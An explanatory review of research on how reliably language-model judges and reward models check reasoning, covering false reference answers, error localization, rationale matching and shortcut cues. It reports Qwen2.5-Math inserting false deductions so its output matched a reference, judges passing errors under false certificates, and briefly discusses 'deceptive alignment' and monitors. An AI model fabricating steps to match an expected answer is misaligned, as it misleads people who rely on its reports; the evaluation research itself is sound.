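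The judges' own improvement followed the same pattern. Seeing the certified answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged by 29.9 percentage points. The share of flawed solutions with right answers that they flagged fell by 8.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 19.6 to a rise of 3.0. The interval doesn't show whether the answer did any harm, but it rules out a benefit near 29.9 points.

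Giving the judges the reference answer also hid large differences in their ability. Without it, Fable 5 had a balanced accuracy of 0.844, while Qwen3-32B scored 0.528, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. With it, Fable 5 flagged 98.8% of the wrong-answer solutions and Qwen3-32B flagged 96.2%.

Localization improved somewhat, so the answer must have helped judges find some errors. But it also raised the share of flawed solutions with a flag after the true first error from 20.9% to 34.7%, while the share with a flag before it fell slightly. We would expect this pattern from judges that start at the wrong conclusion and work backward, though Yeadon and colleagues note that their design can't establish how the judges searched.

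In the fourth condition, once judges saw the certified answer, they flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had passed, but only 18.0% of the flawed right-answer solutions they had passed. They also withdrew correct flags on flawed right-answer solutions 18.9 percentage points more often than judges who were only invited to reconsider.

### Changing the certified answer and nothing else

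Wrong-answer and right-answer solutions may differ in other ways, such as how obvious their errors are. To control for this, Yeadon and colleagues kept each solution fixed and changed only the answer labeled correct in the prompt. They used seven of the judges, leaving out Kimi K3 because its provider doesn't allow the setting that makes outputs nearly repeatable.

In one test, judges reviewed 82 flawed solutions with wrong answers, and each solution's own wrong answer was presented to them as the certified correct one. The judges flagged these solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when they had no answer. The false certificate therefore led judges to pass errors they would have caught with no answer to consult.

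Some of the lost flags might have been vague suspicions, so the researchers looked at the 177 cases in which a judge had correctly identified the faulty step without a reference answer. When the same judge saw the true answer, it passed the solution in only two of those cases. When it saw the matching false answer, it passed 98, or 55.4%. Some of the 177 were probably lucky guesses, but luck can't explain why judges passed so many more solutions after seeing the false answer than after seeing the true one.

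Even strong judges flagged far fewer of these solutions when given the matching false reference answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84.1% without a reference answer and 26.8% with the false one, while Fable 5 fell from 83.3% to 19.2%.

The other test used 50 sound solutions. For each one, the researchers told the judges that the correct answer was a wrong one another model had given to the same question. The judges then flagged solutions 58.0 percentage points more often. In 82.9% of the 199 new flags, they blamed a step in the reasoning instead of the conclusion, although the labels showed no errors in these solutions.

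The 82.9% shows that a judge with an answer key can name a precise location for an error without having found one there. The response format called for the number of the first wrong step and had no option for reporting that an error must exist but can't be found. The percentage doesn't show a special tendency to blame the middle of an argument, because nine steps of a ten-step solution come before the last, and a judge picking at random would usually blame one of them too.

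### When deferring to the answer is reasonable

Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that it can be rational for a judge to rely on a certified answer. If the certification is reliable, a solution that reaches a different answer must contain an error, and the judge should flag it even if every step looks sound. A solution that reaches the same answer is less likely to contain an error.

In the study, all 130 sound solutions had right answers, compared with 24 of the 107 flawed ones. A right answer is therefore about 4.5 times as likely from a sound solution as from a flawed one, and seeing that the answer is right should divide a judge's odds of an error by about 4.5. The judge should then keep its objection only if it had put the probability of an error above about 82%. A starting probability of 75%, or odds of three to one, should fall to 40%, and the judge should pass the solution. A starting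 probability of 90% should fall only to 67%, and the judge should still object.

This calculation assumes that the judge knows these proportions and that its reading of the steps is independent evidence. Still, it suggests that passing a correctly located error can be reasonable if the judge was unsure about it, but not if the judge had checked the step and found it false, because a false equation stays false whatever the final answer is. The judges stated their confidence, so the recorded data could help separate these cases.

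The remaining criticism applies more to the evaluation than to the judge. A balanced accuracy of 0.796 is a fair measure of how well these judges label solutions when someone supplies the answer, but it is weak evidence of how well they check reasoning. The answer is often missing where checking matters most, as when a model works on a problem that nobody has solved. A monitor that must stop a system before it acts has even less information. When Yeadon and colleagues revealed the solutions one step at a time, balanced accuracy was 0.614 and localization accuracy was 0.196. Part of that decline may come from the format, because a judge that gives a verdict on every step has more chances to raise a false alarm.

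Reference answers can also be wrong by accident. Of the 99 questions the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. They corrected the faulty answers for the questions they used. On an uncorrected benchmark, a model that reproduces a wrong reference answer would create the same situation as the matching false certificate.

### Other tests with false references

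*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in ordinary marking. Five models marked 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions. Their marks differed from those of human markers by an average of 9% to 19% of the available marks when they were given no solution, 7% to 11% with the correct solution, and 22% to 38% with a solution corrupted by, for example, a reversed sign or a factor of ten. The models still ranked the answers in roughly the same order as people did. The correlation between the human ranking and the models' average mark was 0.85 without a solution and 0.77 with the corrupted one.

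The models in that study were prompted to mark strictly by comparison with the solution, so some of their deference to it was simply following instructions. In the later experiment, the judges were prompted not to just check whether the final answer matched, so its result is harder to dismiss as instruction-following.

Judges don't always follow the reference answer they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models to grade answers to factual questions strictly by a reference, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of answers correctly by the original reference, but only 49.8% correctly by a randomly chosen substitute. It often rejected answers that matched the substitute. The problem nearly disappeared when the substitute agreed with what a judge already believed, which suggests that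 judges were overruling the reference with their own knowledge.

GPT-5 followed the substitute reference 95.3% of the time. By Lee and colleagues' standard, this is a success because the task was to follow the reference. The same behavior is a weakness when the task is to check the reasoning and the reference is wrong. A test with a false reference measures how a judge weighs two sources of information.

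### How far people agree on the first error

All these localization scores depend on labels that people find hard to agree on. In the pilot for the physics experiment, six annotators each labeled 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 85.9% on whether there was an error. They agreed on the exact step containing the error only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if neighboring steps counted as a match. The largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, in which a solution includes an idea that is later dropped.

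In the main study, the physicists and the debating models named the same step in 51.4% of the cases where both named one, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. A judge's localization accuracy of 0.261 looks less poor when compared with these figures instead of a perfect score. On the 19 solutions where the physicists, the models and the final label all agreed, average localization accuracy was 0.382 when judges didn't see the answer and 0.632 when they saw the certified one. Ambiguous labels therefore lower the scores but don't cause the improvement from seeing the answer.

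Other studies report higher agreement, though on different tasks. *CodeTracer* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, for the critical error in the records of coding agents. The paper's authors did the annotation, and they could start from a failed test and trace the cause backward. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), three people who labeled errors in solutions to logic puzzles agreed 90.7% of the time on average. That figure isn't corrected for chance, and chance agreement is high if most steps get the same label.

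The 24 flawed solutions with right answers are also weak as evidence because many users wouldn't mind if a judge passed most of them. In eight, the error was in an abandoned attempt or was later corrected. Seven made a false side remark, and seven contained a slip that didn't affect the result. In one of these last seven, the same wrong factor entered a calculation twice, and the two copies multiplied to one.

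Only two of the 24 reached the right answer without a valid argument for it. One was for a question about whether a resonance frequency goes up or down with a mute on the bridge of a violin. The answer given was "down", on the grounds that the *amplitude* decreases. The frequency also decreases, so the answer was right by luck. Two cases are too few to show how judges treat serious errors behind right answers.

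The lead author also had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24. The labelers had the reference answer, so they may have overlooked subtle errors in solutions that reached it. The test with matching false certificates is less vulnerable to these problems because it mainly requires knowing that the final answer is wrong, and the two labeling teams agreed on final answers 95.6% of the time.

### Giving the judge a full solution

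A bare answer contains no information about the intermediate steps, so a complete correct solution should help a model more with finding the error. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* tested this on 1,002 solutions to grade-school problems and 2,077 to competition problems. Every solution contained an error, and the model only had to name the first wrong step.

The table shows the results on the competition problems, where a random guess is right 9.5% of the time. In the last column, the reference is the model's own correction of the flawed solution, made with access to the correct one.

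| Model | Solved the problem | Found the error unaided | With a correct solution | With a corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.2% | 19.6% | 24.1% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 24.5% | 34.2% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 85.4% | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 87.3% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

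Even when given the correct solution, all six models missed the error more than half the time. A correct solution can differ greatly from the student's. In one example from the easier set, a student takes six steps to count the kitchens on a space station, while the reference takes three. The student introduces an unknown x that the reference doesn't use, and no intermediate result matches until the student's fourth step.

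Qwen2.5-Math failed differently. When correcting a student's work, it often left the first error in place and added false deductions later so that the ending matched the reference. In one such case, it could solve the problem correctly on its own, including the step it had left wrong.

The study concludes that skill at solving problems has little to do with skill at finding errors. Within each model, the correlation between solving a problem and locating the error in a solution to it was no higher than 0.14. These correlations couldn't have been very high, because the two success rates differ so much. But for GPT-4o on the competition problems, the observed correlation of 0.06 is weak even compared with the maximum possible value of about 0.45. The evidence across models is less clear, because apart from Qwen2.5-Math, the better solvers in the table were mostly better at finding errors too.

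The prompt also asked for only the step number, so the models couldn't check each step in writing before answering. Reasoning models do much better on tests such as ProcessBench, and the low scores here are a poor guide to what current judges can do with a reference solution.

### Solving a problem and catching someone else's error

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured the connection using verdicts instead of locations. Each of 15 models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then judged solutions written by all 15 without seeing a reference answer. The study labelled each solution by its final answer alone, so a flawed solution with the right answer counted as correct.

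Better solvers were generally better judges, but the relationship depended on the difficulty of the problems. On problems that the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the judge's solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, it leveled off at around 0.65 even for the strongest judges.

A judge that compares answers may have the wrong answer itself. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up matching if Bob picks one of the two balls of the same color among his six, so the probability is 1/3. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, correctly counted six possible outcomes and two favorable ones, but still gave the probability as 1/5 and rejected the correct solution.

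A judge that compares a solution's answer with its own can score below chance. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct solution. If the wrong solutions are split evenly between the two wrong options, it also accepts half of them, so its balanced accuracy is (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25. Zhou and colleagues saw below-chance scores on hard logic questions and offer this explanation. Relying on an irrelevant cue such as length would normally leave a judge near 0.5, so scores well below that are a useful sign of answer comparison. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges that used their own answers as references caught many more wrong answers when their own was right, but did worse when it was wrong.

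Judges don't always compare answers, however. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B on the same mathematics problems. A judge that only compared final answers should reject wrong ones at similar rates whichever model wrote them, unless the stronger model tends to make the same mistakes as the judge. Faulty answer keys could also explain part of the drop, but the judge was probably responding to the writing as well.

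Two solutions to one problem illustrate this. The problem asks for the probability that the sum is even when two people each pick one of the first six primes at random. Llama 3.1 8B's solution listed the cases correctly, then contradicted itself and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, caught the contradiction and gave the right answer, 13/18. GPT-4o's solution omitted the case in which both people pick 2, but was otherwise consistent. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution, even though it had solved the problem correctly when judging the other one.

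Proof graders are also swayed by polish. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined the 20 largest disagreements in its comparison of graders and found that 80% involved well-presented proofs with fundamental logical errors. Its explanation is that a reference solution helps a grader tell fluent writing from correct mathematics. An experiment with false certificates can't measure this legitimate benefit of a reference.

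There is some evidence that checking is easier than solving. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems, and they consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But this is a low bar, because a model that approved every step would agree with the human labels on exactly the steps it had written correctly, and so would match its solving score without checking anything.

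A judge that can solve a problem may still be unable to follow someone else's route to the answer. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) used equations as simple as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5, for which a judge can confirm the answer by substitution. When the solutions followed the usual steps, the open model GPT-OSS 20B accepted 98% of the valid ones and named the first error in 98% of the flawed ones. When the solutions included unusual but legitimate steps, such as doubling both sides first, the model rejected 76% of the valid ones and 72% of the flawed ones, so its verdicts no longer indicated whether a solution was valid.

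Its localization accuracy on the flawed solutions fell to 24%, and was about the same whether the final answer was right or wrong. Two of the six kinds of unusual move, squaring both sides and multiplying by an expression containing x, can introduce false roots and need an extra check. A cautious judge might object to these moves, but they make up only a third of the test, so the model must also have rejected many solutions whose only oddity was an unfamiliar step.

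## Comparing judges' stated reasons with human reasons

Many of the answers that judges compare contain no wrong step. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who tells a chatbot that a presentation went terribly. One reply is sympathetic and offers advice in a bulleted list. The other explains that stage fright involves the amygdala and recommends more practice. A judge prefers the first reply because its bullet points are easy to scan. The first reply is also the better one in the reference judgment, but because it is sympathetic.

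When neither reply contains an error for the judge to locate, researchers ask the judge to write down its reasons, then compare them with the reasons people gave for their own choice. This standard is looser than checking whether the judge found the first wrong step in a solution, because two people can prefer the same reply for different and equally good reasons.

### How rationale consistency works

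Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, propose a measure called *rationale consistency*, the average share of the human reasons that a judge also gives. The human reasons come from HelpSteer3, a collection of answer pairs for which expert annotators explained their preferences in writing. The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-5 splits the annotators' comments on each pair into separate points, each about one specific problem. It merges duplicates and drops neutral statements, vague remarks and comments that contradict each other.
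2. The researchers keep pairs with three to seven points. The final set has 1,000 pairs, with an average of 4.37 points each.
3. The judge lists a fixed number of reasons, such as five, in order of importance, and then chooses an answer.
4. Another language model, the matcher, scores how fully the judge's reasons cover each human point, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). A vague reason, such as calling an answer illogical without saying where, scores 0.

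Each of the judge's reasons can count toward only one human point, so a single broad complaint can't earn credit for several. If pair i has n_i human points, and S_i is the highest total score the judge can get under that rule, then over N pairs

rationale consistency = (1/N) Σ_i S_i / n_i.

In one comparison of two stories, for example, the annotators made three points. One was that a story confusingly gave a dragon the same name as another character. Gemini 2.0 Flash received 0.25 for mentioning the dragon but not the confusion. Its other reasons, such as "better plot", received nothing, so its score for the pair was 0.25 / 3, or 0.08.

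The formula measures recall, so a judge scores higher by covering more of the human points, and its score does not drop if it also lists false or trivial reasons.

Wang and colleagues show how two judges can make the same choice with very different scores. A user asks for "powerful ads" for something called Tips, based on the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. Answer A has four slogans with hashtags. Answer B has three slogans, labeled in the heading as fewer than 100 characters. The annotators and two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, all prefer B.

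| Annotators' point | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | missed | matched |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | missed | missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | missed | matched |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | missed | matched |

o3-mini praised B for its emoji, its clearly labeled options and its heading about the character limit. It treated the heading as a point in B's favor without checking the length of either answer. Its rationale consistency on this pair is 0, compared with 0.75 for o3.

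The annotators' list is less reliable than an answer key, though. Three of A's four slogans exceed 100 characters only if the hashtags count, and the user never said whether the limit was in characters or words. The last point in the table is a criticism of B, the answer everyone chose, so a judge that gave only the reasons for its choice would score at most 0.75. The measure shows how many of the recorded problems a judge mentions, which isn't quite the same as why it prefers one answer.

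### The comparison of 19 models

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, most of them from 2025. Models that chose correctly more often also tended to give more of the human reasons, but there were clear exceptions. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, yet its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro on accuracy but scored well below it on rationale consistency. Among the leading models, rationale consistency varied much more than accuracy.

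The ranking doesn't seem to depend much on the matcher. When the researchers replaced the usual one, Qwen3 Plus, with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, the scores typically changed by only 0.006, and the two sets of scores had an R² of 0.983. The two matchers therefore give each judge nearly the same average, but they could still differ on individual pairs or make the same mistakes.

The researchers also built a second test from creative writing, with different annotators. The models ranked in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.85), although Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to first place. In the main test, GPT-5 put the human points into their final wording and might have favored its own way of describing problems. Gemini 3 Flash worded the points for the creative-writing set, so the similar ranking makes this bias less of a concern. But the creative-writing set kept only the 207 of 350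 pairs on which the annotators agreed, so it probably overrepresents pairs with obvious reasons.

Wang and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for judges that choose correctly for reasons unlike the human ones. In AI safety research, that term usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals during training so that it can pursue different goals later. Their experiment didn't test for that. o3-mini's reasons were superficial, but we can't tell from the experiment whether it was hiding better ones or would act differently when unobserved. Lai and colleagues call the same pattern "spurious correctness", which implies nothing about a model's goals.

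### Why the best score is only 0.4

Even the best models had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4, meaning they matched between one and two of the four or five human points on a typical pair. Wang and colleagues conclude that there is substantial room for improvement. How much the models could improve depends on what a careful person would score.

The limit of five reasons explains little of the shortfall. Five reasons can't cover six or seven points, but pairs average 4.37 points, so the limit can't lower the highest possible score below about 0.90, however the points are distributed across pairs.

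A more serious problem is that people don't mention everything they notice. Suppose each annotator mentions any given problem half the time, independently of the others. Three annotators together will record 87.5% of the problems. A fourth, just as careful, will mention half the problems on their combined list and score 0.5. With these made-up numbers, a judge at 0.4 would be close to human performance. Scoring each annotator's comments in the existing data against those of the other two could give the real figure. The closest human result comes from Recchia and colleagues' test, in which programmers' explanations of bad arguments matched another expert's 59.6% of the time. That test asked for the flaw in one argument, which is an easier target than a list of four or five problems.

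The list can also omit a good reason that an annotator gave. In one pair, a user insists that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher, and one answer suggests that the user means Geoffrey Howe. An annotator commented that Hurd's first name was Douglas (Douglas Hurd was a minister under Thatcher), but GPT-5 left this out of the list because it wasn't a criticism of either answer. When GPT-5 later acted as the judge, it objected that the answer had turned to Howe and ignored Douglas Hurd. The objection was fair but earned no credit. GPT-5 still got full marks because its other reasons covered all three points on the list, but a judge that gave only the Hurd objection would have scored zero.

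### How often a correct choice comes with the wrong reasons

A judge with low recall may still give good reasons, since it could give the one decisive reason and omit three minor ones. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how often a correct choice comes with a flawed critique, the written assessment that precedes the choice. This paper and the study by Wang and colleagues discussed above come from different teams at Alibaba. Both use HelpSteer3, so they share their human standard and are independent only in method.

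A language model extracts the core arguments from the judge's critique and the human one, leaving out minor complaints. It then computes an F1 score from precision (the share of the judge's arguments that people also made) and recall (the share of the human arguments that the judge also made). A critique counts as sound if its F1 is above 0.5. By this standard, critiques were flawed for 26.10% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 33.62% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44.24% of those made by a 7-billion-parameter version of the judge RM-R1.

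Zongqi Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of possible answers. A judge choosing between two answers will be right half the time by guessing, while a model solving a mathematics problem is unlikely to reach the right number through bad reasoning. They checked solutions to 500 competition problems and found that correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare. But on the harder olympiad problems in ProcessBench, about half of the solutions with correct answers contained an error, even though those problems have just as many possible answers.

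If a judge guesses at random whenever it lacks a sound reason, its lucky guesses should be about as common as its wrong choices. The table tests this with results from Zongqi Wang and colleagues and from Lai and colleagues, who made a similar measurement on HelpSteer3. The figures are per 100 pairs, calculated from each study's accuracy and mismatch rates and rounded.

| Study | Judge | Right, with matching reasons | Right, without them | Wrong |
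|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zongqi Wang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61 | 21 | 18 |
| Zongqi Wang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 | 27 | 20 |
| Zongqi Wang and colleagues | RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 36 | 29 | 35 |
| Lai and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 10 | 22 |
| Lai and colleagues | GPT-5, reasoning mode | 67 | 9 | 24 |
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 45 | 30 | 26 |
| Lai and colleagues | RRM-32B | 31 | 44 | 25 |

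The first three rows fit the prediction fairly well. If these judges were guessing, they had no useful surface cue to follow, and correcting for chance would remove the gap.

RRM-32B, an open judge trained to reason before choosing, doesn't fit the prediction that lucky and unlucky guesses should be about equal in number. It was right without matching reasons in 44 pairs and wrong in only 25, so something other than luck must have helped it. That could be a surface cue, or a good reason missing from the human comments. GPT-5 has the opposite discrepancy, with more wrong choices than guessing would explain. It was right without matching reasons in nine pairs. If those were lucky guesses, there should be about nine unlucky ones, which leaves 15 wrong choices unexplained. In some of these, GPT-5 may have disagreed with the annotators about which answer was better.

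The near balance in the first three rows could also be a coincidence. When a judge and the annotators choose different answers, their reasons will rarely match, because they are arguing for opposite choices. Zongqi Wang and colleagues found that wrong choices almost always came with flawed critiques, but this would be true even if the judge had reasoned carefully and reached a different conclusion.

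Reasoning before answering usually helped in Lai and colleagues' tests. With extended reasoning, the share of GPT-5's correct choices that lacked the reference reason fell from 20.5% to 11.7%, but DeepSeek-V3.2's share rose from 24.9% to 29.5%.

### How the standard changes the result

Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices on the same collection lacked matching reasons 26.10% of the time in one study and 12.4% in the other. Lai and colleagues asked their grader whether the judge had identified the decisive factors behind the human preference, instead of computing an overlap.

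A critique can fail on the overlap score even if it makes half or all of the human arguments. Suppose the annotators made two core arguments. A judge that makes one of them and adds one of its own has a precision and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.5, which counts as flawed. A judge that makes both human arguments passes if it adds three others but fails if it adds four, even if all four are valid.

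In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied measures from both Alibaba papers to judges they had trained. Their 12-billion-parameter judge's critiques had an average F1 overlap with human critiques of 19.36 out of 100, but only 17.14% of its correct choices counted as having unreliable critiques. The judge's reasons therefore look almost unrelated to the human ones on the first measure but usually sound on the second. The second measure considers only core arguments, which probably explains much of the difference. A percentage of "right for the wrong reasons" is hard to interpret without knowing the rule used to match the judge's reasons with human ones.

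### Good reasons that nobody wrote down

Zongqi Wang and colleagues checked how often matching misclassifies a critique by labeling 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and comparing the labels with the automatic scores. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the matcher, the F1 scores for core arguments agreed with 45 of the 49 labels. At most four sound critiques, or 8% of the sample, could therefore have failed because their reasons differed from the annotators'. With so few items, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be from 3% to 19%. A rate of 19% would be a large part of an inconsistency rate of 26%.

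The same 49 critiques also provide the best argument for using human reasons, because the graders agreed with the labels much more often when they had human comments, even incomplete ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with only 36 of the labels when it assessed the critiques without seeing the human ones. GPT-5 mini agreed with 24 without the human critiques, and with 42 when it compared the critiques' core arguments with the humans'.

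Lai and colleagues accept that a strict comparison could penalize valid alternative reasons, but argue that this seldom happens. Strong models from different companies usually give the reference reason when they choose correctly. If many pairs had several equally good reasons, these models should miss the reference more often.

That argument would be stronger if people, rather than Gemini 3 Pro, had written the references. For each HelpSteer3 pair, Gemini combined the annotators' comments into a single explanation. It also graded the judges, and when it was itself the judge, it had the lowest mismatch rate on that collection, 5.6%. On two other collections, it had no human comments. The researchers gave it the preferred answer and told it to explain the preference, so each reference was itself a justification for a verdict chosen in advance. If it found no important difference, it was told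 to cite minor factors such as formatting. Its own mismatch rates on those collections were 1.7% and 1.6%.

GPT-5's low rate can't come from agreeing with itself, but strong models may share habits of explanation that people lack. Lai and colleagues checked the grader against people on 53 critiques by Qwen3-14B, where it reached an F1 of 0.90. If F1 treats matching reasons as the positive class, that score is less impressive than it sounds. A grader that passed everything would score about 0.75, because about 60% of that judge's critiques passed on HelpSteer3 as a whole.

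Human reasons also vary between groups, so a judge whose reasons don't match one group's might match another's. Zongqi Wang and colleagues warn that HelpSteer3's critiques may not suit populations with different regional or cultural preferences.

### Reasons that didn't drive the verdict

A judge may give the same reasons as humans without having used them to reach its verdict, just as it may correctly locate a flaw without having based its verdict on it. In the 19-model comparison, Binghai Wang and colleagues ask for the reasons first, which gives the reasons a chance to influence the choice but doesn't ensure that they do. When the same researchers trained a judge only to match human reasons, its verdicts stopped agreeing with its own explanations.

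*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) changed the labels attached to summaries and examined how judges then explained their verdicts. Their explanations were often rationalizations. The study covers only summarization and gives no confidence intervals, so it is weak evidence of how common this is in other tasks.

The uncertainty applies to bad reasons as well as good ones, because each model's list would look the same whether or not the reasons on it determined the choice. o3 could have preferred the second set of ads for its tidy layout and then found two reasonable objections to the first. o3-mini could have responded to the missing product name without mentioning it.

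## Predicting verdicts from surface features and partial inputs

A judge's stated reasons may have played no part in its verdict, so some researchers ignore them and test the verdict directly. They remove the information the judge needs to find the flaw, then check whether its accuracy falls. In Andy's problem, only the question mentions the walk home, so a judge that sees the flawed solution without the question cannot notice that the solution leaves the walk out. If it rejects solutions like this one just as often without the question, its accuracy must come from something other than finding the flaw.

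Researchers run this *partial-input test* in two ways. They can train a new classifier on the reduced input, which shows whether the data contain cues that a judge could use as a shortcut. Or they can give the reduced input to an existing judge, which shows how much that judge's verdicts depend on the missing part.

### Guessing the label without the premise

The test became widely known through natural language inference, the task in McCoy and colleagues' study of word overlap. To build the largest datasets, researchers showed online workers a sentence, called the premise, and asked them to write three more: one that must be true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that can't be. For a photo caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

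In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the premises. On the SNLI dataset, it chose the right label out of three 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, which covers more kinds of text, it scored about 53%, compared with 35%. The workers' wording gave clues to the label. They often used "no" or "nobody" in sentences that contradicted the premise, and generic words such as "animal" in sentences that followed from it.

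Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. They note that some of this success could be legitimate, because a model may know facts about the world. Someone who knows some biology can accept "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", a sentence from one of the datasets, without seeing the premise.

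A system that sees the full input may not rely on a cue just because the data contains it. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test pairs into easy ones, which their premise-blind classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three systems that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such systems rely heavily on the cues, and the drop is consistent with that. But a system that used only the same cues as the premise-blind classifier would have scored near zero on the hard pairs, so this one must have used much other information.

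Data can also contain cues that a partial-input test misses. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an artificial dataset with a code letter in each sentence. A with B means that the first sentence implies the second, A with F means a contradiction, and A with D means neither. The two letters together always reveal the label, though neither does alone. Length can be a similar cue when a judge compares two answers. The judge needs both answers to tell which is longer, so a test that hid one could miss that shortcut.

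### Reward models that don't see the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave partial inputs to four existing reward models for mathematics. They removed the question, the first half of the solution's steps, the last half, or every step except the final answer. In another version, they kept the question but replaced its numbers with random ones.

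Removing only the question changed the scores least and kept the ranking of the candidates closest to the original. The scores changed most when only the final answer remained. The table shows the effect on best-of-N selection, measured by average accuracy over four sets of problems. The Skywork models chose from 16 solutions and the Llama models from eight, written by a much weaker model.

| Reward model | No reward model | Full input | No question | No first half | No last half |
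|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| Skywork process model, 7 billion | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 64.5 |
| Llama model that scores whole solutions, 8 billion | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.6 |
| Llama process model, 8 billion | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 29.7 |

Xu and colleagues describe the first model's drop from 66.5 to 66.1 as minor, but this model had improved the result by only 2.1 points to begin with. Across the study's ten comparisons, some with smaller pools, the reward models still kept between 50% and 93% of their benefit when they couldn't see the question.

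Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is coherent instead of whether it answers the question. However, a judge may have legitimate grounds for rejecting a solution without seeing the question. Writing 7 × 8 = 54 is an error whatever the question was, and so is a step that contradicts an earlier one. Many solutions also restate the facts they use, which lets a careful reader reconstruct much of the problem. Catching these errors from the solution alone is not a shortcut, since a person checking the work without the question would catch them too.

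The experiment with random numbers also suggests that the models compare a solution with whatever question they are given, although they can often judge it without one. Changing the numbers moved the scores much more than removing the question did, especially on grade-school problems. Pairing solutions with unrelated questions also hurt selection more than leaving the question out.

A more precise version of the test would sort the flaws by whether a judge can see them without the question. Removing the question should barely reduce a sound judge's accuracy on misspelled formulas and bad arithmetic, but should reduce it to chance on omissions like the missing walk home. Any accuracy above chance on those omissions would have to come from a cue.

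Removing the last half of the steps eliminated nearly all of the Skywork models' benefit, while the Llama models kept 60% and 75% of theirs. This fits the earlier evidence that some process reward models depend heavily on the final answer, since removing the last steps removes that answer. But it also removes any errors in those steps.

### Predicting verdicts from parts of speech

Researchers can also look for shortcuts by trying to predict a judge's verdicts from simple features of the answers, without changing the judge's input. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this in *From Calculation to Adjudication* for language models that judged pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. The judge had to decide whether both solutions were correct, only the first, only the second, or neither.

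The researchers trained classifiers to predict these verdicts from two kinds of features, the words in the solutions and the sequence of parts of speech. In the second kind, "Andy walks home" becomes noun, verb, adverb. A classifier given only parts of speech can't check a calculation, because its input doesn't show which numbers the solution contains. It still predicted about 70% of the verdicts, and the classifiers that used words predicted up to 76%.

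These figures need a baseline, because the judges answered "both correct" more than half the time. The table gives the result from the better of two classifiers for each kind of feature.

| Judge | Always guessing "both correct" | From parts of speech | From words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.8% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 54.9% | 69.8% | 73.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.2% | 72.3% | 75.8% |
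| Gemma 2 27B | 52.6% | 70.2% | 72.3% |

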